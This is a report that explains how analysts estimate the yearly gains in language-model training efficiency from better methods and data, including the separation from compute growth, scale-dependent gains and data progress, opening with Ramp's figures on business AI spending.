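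In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian attributed the slowdown mainly to falling prices for frontier models and better models at every level. Businesses had also begun to limit employees' budgets and send simpler requests to cheaper models. Long-term contracts did little to prevent the slowdown because many customers negotiated discounts without committing to unusually high spending.

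October's figures were similar. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new record, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. Token spending rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. At the lower price, businesses would have needed to buy about 27% more tokens to keep spending level, and these figures imply that they bought 27% to 29% more. Use therefore grew slightly more than enough to offset the lower price.

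Over a longer period, token use clearly grew enough to outweigh falling prices. Ramp's price index fell 48% from its peak in late February to October, so spending would have nearly halved if token use hadn't changed. Instead, spending reached a record, which suggests that businesses were buying at least 1.9 times as many tokens. The slowdown since August may mean that use is no longer growing fast enough to outweigh falling prices, or it may be a pause after the unusually large rise in July.

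Ramp found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, a typical firm in this group spent $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. OpenAI's own researchers use even more. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported in September that the median researcher there used over $600 of tokens a day at API prices, or more than $12,000 in a month with 21 working days. If such heavy use spread to ordinary companies, it could outweigh further price cuts, but Kharazian doubts that every industry needs it.

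Agents that work without supervision could also increase use, since they can run at night and at weekends. Ramp's economists looked for signs of this in businesses' token use by day of the week. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). This suggests that employees still start most of the work, though an agent started on a weekday may run for hours.

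Some of the growth now comes from outside programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they spent less than in the summer. Customer service and support grew from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3%. Much of this work can use fast, inexpensive models, so a large increase in tasks may add relatively little to spending.

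## How do analysts separate better methods from more compute?

A new model can outperform an older one because its developer used more training compute, better methods and data, or both. Compute has grown while methods have improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Most estimates of the yearly gain from methods and data fall between about 3× and 60×.

### A curve that moves left

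Suppose a developer trains a series of models with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. If we plot the models' ability against the logarithm of compute, the points fall roughly on a rising line. The developer then improves its methods and trains a second series. The new models reach each level of ability with less compute, so their line lies to the left of the old one.

Analysts measure the improvement from better methods as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the developer would have had to increase compute to get the same benefit from the old methods. If reaching some ability took 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods and takes 2 × 10²⁴ with the new ones, the gain is 5×, and algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better data, because the usual measurements don't separate them from gains from better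 algorithms.

Effective compute combines the growth in compute with the growth in efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a developer uses 5 times as much compute as last year and its methods are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold, meaning that with last year's methods it would have needed 15 times last year's compute to get the same result. Usually nobody has trained a model with the old methods and that much compute, so analysts have to infer how well it would have done.

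The gain is the same at every level of ability only if the lines for the older and newer methods are parallel, which most published estimates assume. If they aren't, the estimate depends on which year's performance is the target. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes, the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance may differ from the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance.

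### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports an early measurement of efficiency gains since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained later models from public code and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much arithmetic.

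A 44-fold gain over seven years means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute used in the largest AI training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

The result depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had ended there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown still thought 44× was probably too low as a measure of overall progress, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Progress was faster in translation, where a 2017 model called the Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

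Because Hernandez and Brown trained the models themselves, they knew how much compute each one used. Retraining frontier language models would cost far too much, so later analysts have mostly relied on published scores and outside estimates of compute.

### Following one level of ability

The simplest method for language models resembles the AlexNet comparison:

1. Choose a score on some test.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
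3. Keep each model that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× a year, so the compute needed for a given score halved about every three months. A weighted average came to 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

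Two Alibaba models illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, although it used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 46-fold a year.

Scher calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that already exists. Unlike the first developer to reach it, they know that the ability is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that have it. Better methods may contribute less at the frontier, where developers are trying to reach new abilities. Scher's overall guess for catch-up progress over the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

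### A scaling law that improves with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model that doesn't require choosing a particular score. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by loss on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and assumed that each parameter and each training token becomes more valuable every year:

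L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The new constants n and d are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out the constant E because their data couldn't determine it well. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up:

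yearly gain in efficiency = e^(n + d)

The fitted values imply that n is about 0.06 and d about 0.9, which gives a gain of 2.6× a year. The full analysis found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×.

These values suggest that almost all the gain came from using data more efficiently, but neither rate on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero. A higher estimate of the gain from parameters comes with a lower estimate of the gain from data, so the total is much more certain than how it divides between the two.

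A similar problem makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. If every developer had used exactly five times more compute each year, no statistical method could have separated the effect of compute from the effect of time. The calculation works only because developers released models of very different sizes in the same year. Larger models and better methods still tended to arrive together, which is partly why the interval is wide.

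Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer reduced loss by about 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, achieving the same reduction with older designs would have taken about 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Epoch AI equates this gain with almost two years of ordinary progress in methods.

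From 2014 to 2023, the estimated gain in efficiency was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Compute therefore contributed more than methods did. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data differ by that much.

The study also measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell, as Scher later did. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level and every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model. These rates, about 4× and 1.7× a year, are on either side of the main result, so the choice of method can't fully explain why Scher's figure is so much higher. Scher studied later models and used benchmarks, which also reflect improvements in post-training.

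### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmark scores are closer to practical use than loss is, but models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a scale where a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

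They then related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by this factor:

yearly gain in efficiency = exp(Δb / k)

Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Meta trained its first LLaMA models in four sizes with the same methods and data, and the slope of their ability against ln(compute) gives k = 0.18. Subtracting 0.18 × ln(compute) from each frontier model's ability leaves b, the part that compute doesn't explain. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.30 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.30 / 0.18), or about 5, each year.

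A rough check gives a similar answer. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. If their training compute grew 5× a year, compute accounted for 0.18 × ln(5), or 0.29, of that rise, and better methods and data for the other 0.26. The two contributions are almost equal, and the second implies an efficiency gain of about 4.2× a year.

The answer changes considerably when k comes from a different family of models:

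| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A lower k affects the result in two ways: it attributes less of the past improvement to compute, which makes b rise faster, and it means matching any given rise in b would take more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Averaging k across the three families gives their main estimate of 6× a year.

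They left out models known to be distilled, because the compute for the final training run doesn't include the compute used for the teacher model. Scher kept distilled models, because a developer catching up can use existing models as teachers.

### The estimates side by side

Some of the ranges in the table are statistical intervals, while Scher's shows how much the result varied between scores.

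| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Frontier language models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, following one level of ability | Language models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
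| Scher | Language models, 2023 to 2025, median result | 16× | 2× to 30,000× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the first author of two of these studies, presents the final estimate as an informal judgement that could easily change. Epoch AI has also recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with updated data, and the new interval, 1.5× to 64×, is much wider than the original.

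Other evidence suggests a gain of several times a year. GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. From this difference, Epoch AI estimates progress of 2× to 5× a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He can see internal data that outside analysts can't.

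*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gave a lower figure in October, about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It pooled four estimates, including one for inference, one for image recognition and one that counted only gains that don't depend on a model's scale. It did not include Scher's result or the *Rosetta Stone* one, so the lower figure reflects a different choice of evidence more than a new measurement.

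The choice of estimate matters for policy. Some proposals for regulating AI apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that better methods could let developers train dangerous models below such a threshold. It cites efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year. The compute needed for a given ability falls 100-fold in a little over four years at 3×, and in less than 14 months at 60×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower range of 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study.

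### Some developers are more efficient than others

The statistical model in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low.

Suppose developer A uses 10 times as much compute as developer B in the same year, and A's methods also make each unit of compute 10 times as effective. A's effective compute is then 100 times B's. An analyst who sees only the difference in compute will attribute the whole hundredfold gain to a tenfold increase in compute. The analyst will then give compute too much credit for progress over time and methods too little.

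Analysts can instead overestimate progress in methods if better methods let a developer use less compute. Suppose B uses 10 times as much compute as A, but its methods are only a third as efficient. B's effective compute is then only 3.3 times A's, so the analyst underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much progress to methods.

Whitfill used simulated data to test how large the error could be when the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to come with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to come with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact estimates depend on how much variation between developers Whitfill assumed.

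Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate was too high. In experiments that kept methods fixed, the exponent β, which measures how quickly loss falls as training data grow, was about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. The rate of progress in their model is inversely proportional to β, so using the experimental value would cut the rate to about a ninth. The compute needed would halve about every six years instead of every eight months, and the yearly gain would be about 1.1× instead of 2.7×.

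Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the exponents could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study had already suggested one such reason. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and scaling laws with quite different exponents can fit the data about equally well in that range. Anson Ho still considers the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

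Later studies partly avoid this problem. The *Rosetta Stone* study estimates the effect of compute within families of models built with the same methods, so differences between developers can't distort that estimate. It still finds progress of about 6× a year, but this result comes from only three families, all made by Meta.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tackled the differences between developers directly. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

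log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The developer effect captures lasting differences between developers, and the period effect captures progress they all shared. The period effect rose by 0.69 from the first period, which ended in September 2023, to the last, which began in July 2024. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as about 7.5 times more compute, calculated as 10^(0.69 / 0.79). This is the exp(Δb / k) formula with base-10 logarithms.

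The gain averages about 3.5× a year over the time between the two periods, but all of it had appeared by the middle period, so it may not represent a steady trend. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the whole study was only about 2.2× and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

The differences between developers were much larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Developer effects can't correct for that variation, so if companies give the most compute to their most promising methods, some of the bias that Whitfill described will remain.

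These differences help explain why tracking the compute needed to reach one level of ability gives such high estimates. In the same data, the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a guessing-adjusted score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, on a log scale, to shared progress. Most of the rest came from a change of developer, since the first model to reach the score was from Google and the most efficient later one was from Nvidia, a company with a larger developer effect.

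GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that whole gap came from one month of progress, the same pace would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. More likely, OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

### Missing data and targeted benchmarks

Small errors in compute can also have a huge effect on the yearly figure over such a short interval. Epoch AI's own estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 put the ratio at about 7.6 instead of 5, which would raise the yearly figure to about 36 billion. The leading companies rarely publish training compute, so analysts often have only rough estimates.

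Mertens and colleagues found that more compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This finding relies partly on outside compute estimates, such as one of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Compute was still the main factor when they removed all the models whose figures came from the same source.

Errors in compute estimates don't cancel out when analysts follow one level of ability. A model whose estimate is far too low looks like a new record and changes the trend, while one whose estimate is too high usually drops out of the comparison. Early versions of Scher's analysis produced rates as high as 200× a year, largely because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

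Each of Scher's lines also depends on only two to eight models, and their slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest began with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same threshold with much less compute. Critics suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used compute inefficiently, had inflated the overall result. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, but the median stayed at 16×.

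Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes methods seem to improve faster than they do on other work. Results in mathematics are consistent with this. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of competition mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers had focused on mathematics.

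Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found that mathematics was unusual. They estimated the score the best models achieve at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether the curve still held for later models. It predicted the upper limit of later scores well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If methods had improved several-fold each year for every kind of task, the older curves should have become outdated on more benchmarks. A single yearly rate of improvement may therefore hide large differences between tasks.

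Anson Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The size of the effect is unknown.

### Why post-training is hard to measure

The 2024 study leaves out post-training. It measures only how well models predict ordinary text, so a new post-training technique could make a model much better at mathematics without changing the model's measured efficiency.

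Studies based on benchmarks capture the improvement from post-training, but their compute figures usually cover only pretraining. This made little difference while post-training used little compute. Scher believes post-training compute was still below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of models in the 2023 to 2025 data, though not for Grok 4. As that share grows, leaving it out will make new models look more efficient than they are.

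Reasoning models also write more when they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, although each token took much less arithmetic. Its 11-fold saving in training compute therefore doesn't show how well it would score if it had to answer as briefly as the older model.

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the gain from early reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they concluded that these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. The gain was roughly 10× on tests such as GPQA and MATH, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of how much pretraining the reasoning techniques saved.

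A jump of this kind makes the yearly rate depend heavily on the period measured. Suppose pretraining efficiency improves 3× a year and reasoning adds a single 10× gain. Efficiency then improves 30× in the year of the jump, but an average of about 6.5× a year over a three-year period that includes it. The later estimates may be higher than the 2024 one partly because they include the switch to reasoning models.

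There is little evidence on how fast post-training improves from year to year. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study with rough estimates of 5× to 30× for the gains from individual techniques. Anthropic has informally estimated a gain of 3× a year, without explaining how it got that figure. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a reliable trend.

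## Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods and data had improved 10× a year in that time, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs aren't that different. The two main explanations for such high estimates are that a few old changes in method may have become more valuable as developers used more compute, or that better training data may have accounted for most of the gains.

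### When a new method makes the curve steeper

Effective compute cleanly separates the contribution of new methods from that of added compute only if the old and new curves are parallel. In the formula ability = k × ln(compute) + b, the curves are parallel when a new method raises b without changing k.

If a method raises k as well, from k₁ to k₂, the line becomes steeper and the gain grows with compute:

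compute-equivalent gain = constant × compute^((k₂ − k₁) / k₁)

If k rises by half, the gain grows with the square root of compute, so a method that saves 2× at 10²⁰ FLOP saves 20× at 10²² FLOP. A developer that moves from the first scale to the second becomes ten times as efficient, relative to the old method, without inventing anything. There is no single right way to divide the credit between the method and the extra compute, because the improvement depends on both.

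Ho, Denain and colleagues considered whether their benchmark-based estimate of 6× a year depends on scale. They left the question for later work because testing it would require frontier models trained at very different scales.

### Many small changes and one large one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study estimated for the decade to 2023. Gundlach also led the study of inference prices discussed earlier, but this time the researchers trained models themselves. Unless otherwise stated, the figures here come from the latest version of the paper.

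They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | What it does | Newer choice compared with older | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | Before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
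| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding | Records the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Transforms numbers within each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Several common schedules | Under 1.05× |

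Together, the changes improved efficiency even less than these figures suggest. Reverting four components at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7× advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

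Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model to a car. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total efficiency gain at this scale to only about 76×, far below 22,000×.

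### The Transformer's growing advantage

In the next experiments, the researchers trained each design at a range of sizes. They fitted a curve to the loss above about 1.9, the lowest that any model could reach on this text. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced this excess loss by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer.

The difference in slope is small, but its effect grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. By contrast, the modern Transformer and one with four older components had almost the same slope, as did Transformers trained with the two optimisers.

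The other gain that grew with scale came from switching to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues works about as well for small models but wastes more and more compute as models grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The shares again come from logarithms:

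| Source of the gain | Factor | Log₁₀ of the factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows together make up 88% of the total. The third includes an assumed 2× gain from mixture of experts. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, changes the researchers didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

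The 3.7× figure uses the original constants in the Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4×. Using them would attribute less of the gain to the Chinchilla rule and more to the Transformer, but the total and the 88% share would stay the same.

### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Suppose developers adopt a new design in year 0, when it is 10 times as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. They then increase compute tenfold each year and change nothing else.

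| Year | Training compute | Efficiency relative to the old design | Efficiency relative to the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 10²¹ FLOP | 20× | 1× |
| 2 | 10²² FLOP | 40× | 1× |
| 3 | 10²³ FLOP | 80× | 1× |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against the old design but doesn't improve when measured against the new one. Both columns are correct, but only the second shows that nobody has found a better method since year 0.

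Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing amounts of compute. The models become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is therefore assuming that compute will keep growing, even if the forecast is supposed to be about methods alone.

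### How far can such small experiments reach?

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule. The reconstruction applies to models trained with about 65,000 times as much compute. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the estimate over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

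The total has also changed between versions. Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives 6,930× for the same period, about twice the latest figure. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes an earlier version, puts the share of the two scale-dependent changes at 91%, but for 2025 levels of compute. Some commentators still quote totals above 20,000×, which also come from an earlier version and a higher level of compute.

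The evidence for the LSTM's slope is weaker than the evidence for the Transformer's. The Transformer's slope agrees with that of a larger study, but researchers have published little on how LSTMs scale, and better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern. They trained Transformers of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. They couldn't fit a reliable curve with 16 combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes. However, a 2021 study of speech models that Gundlach and colleagues cite also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

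Some of the "constant" gains may also depend on scale. Lourie and colleagues found that placing normalisation before each block, the largest gain in the first table, helped more as models grew from 4 to 134 million parameters. But they warn against extending such curves much further, and one of their own fits predicts that the older placement will do better at larger sizes.

The evidence is stronger for mixture of experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of more than 7× over ordinary models at 10²² FLOP when about 3% of the parameters are active, and finds that the gain increases with compute. Using 7× instead of the assumed 2× would raise the reconstruction to about 11,800× and make a larger share of it depend on scale. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites experiments with gains of 3× to 6×, and argues that many comparisons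 understate the benefit because they don't give mixture-of-experts models enough training data.

The study doesn't cover post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) says reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed at some attempts before the training can reinforce anything. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

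### Better data as the main cause

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that analysts credit algorithms for gains that came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in design and training method, yet far better on benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what the benchmarks test.

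Spending on training data also supports this view. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. But he acknowledged that his case relied more on experience than on detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

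Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. (Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, is not the Patel who led the SemiAnalysis tests.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

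At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 times the largest run in the LSTM study, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0× and the newer recipe 3.7×. On a log scale, the data gain was about two thirds of the sum of the two. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, but as in Gundlach's experiments, combining improvements measured one at a time overstates the total.

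The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that later changes to the Transformer saved little compute in small models. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their results exclude the gain from adopting that architecture, the largest change in the other study. The studies also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset throughout and measured loss, so their experiments could not detect a benefit from better data. Data that resembles benchmark questions should also improve benchmark scores more than it improves a model's predictions of ordinary text. Such data is therefore a better explanation for the high estimates from benchmarks than for the 22,000-fold gain, which was based on loss.

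Data gains may instead shrink with scale. A large model has more capacity to absorb poor text than a small one, and filtering too strictly leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The 12× figure may therefore be too high for frontier models. But it may also be too low, because Patel and Han left out synthetic data and expert-written material, on which developers now spend heavily. Their recipe figure has a similar problem, because many design changes mainly keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

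### What counts as algorithmic progress?

Part of the disagreement is about what the term includes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes divides it into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Model design, optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from a well-tuned Transformer itself |
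| Longer context windows | Smaller KV caches | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower precision | Can be large, but has a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, size uncertain |
| New abilities | Reasoning, image input | Not measurable as efficiency |

The third category is easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company might call this recovery a 1.5× gain from better algorithms, but an analyst who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a utilisation of 60% has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that this double-counting inflates Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year,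 or roughly 16,000× over seven years.

Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He suggests the reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), optimisation (2.5×) and data (8×), but he chose these guesses to fit the total. If they are right, learning algorithms and data together improved by about 1.7× a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57×.

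Progress on small models looks much faster when measured by training time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Training time also falls when software makes better use of the chips, so this figure probably includes much of Byrnes's third category.

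### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

If most efficiency gains depend on scale, they are partly a result of growth in compute and would slow if that growth slowed. Using the larger totals from the earlier version of Gundlach's study, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. It estimates that if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, with nearly all of that gain coming from the single switch to Transformers.

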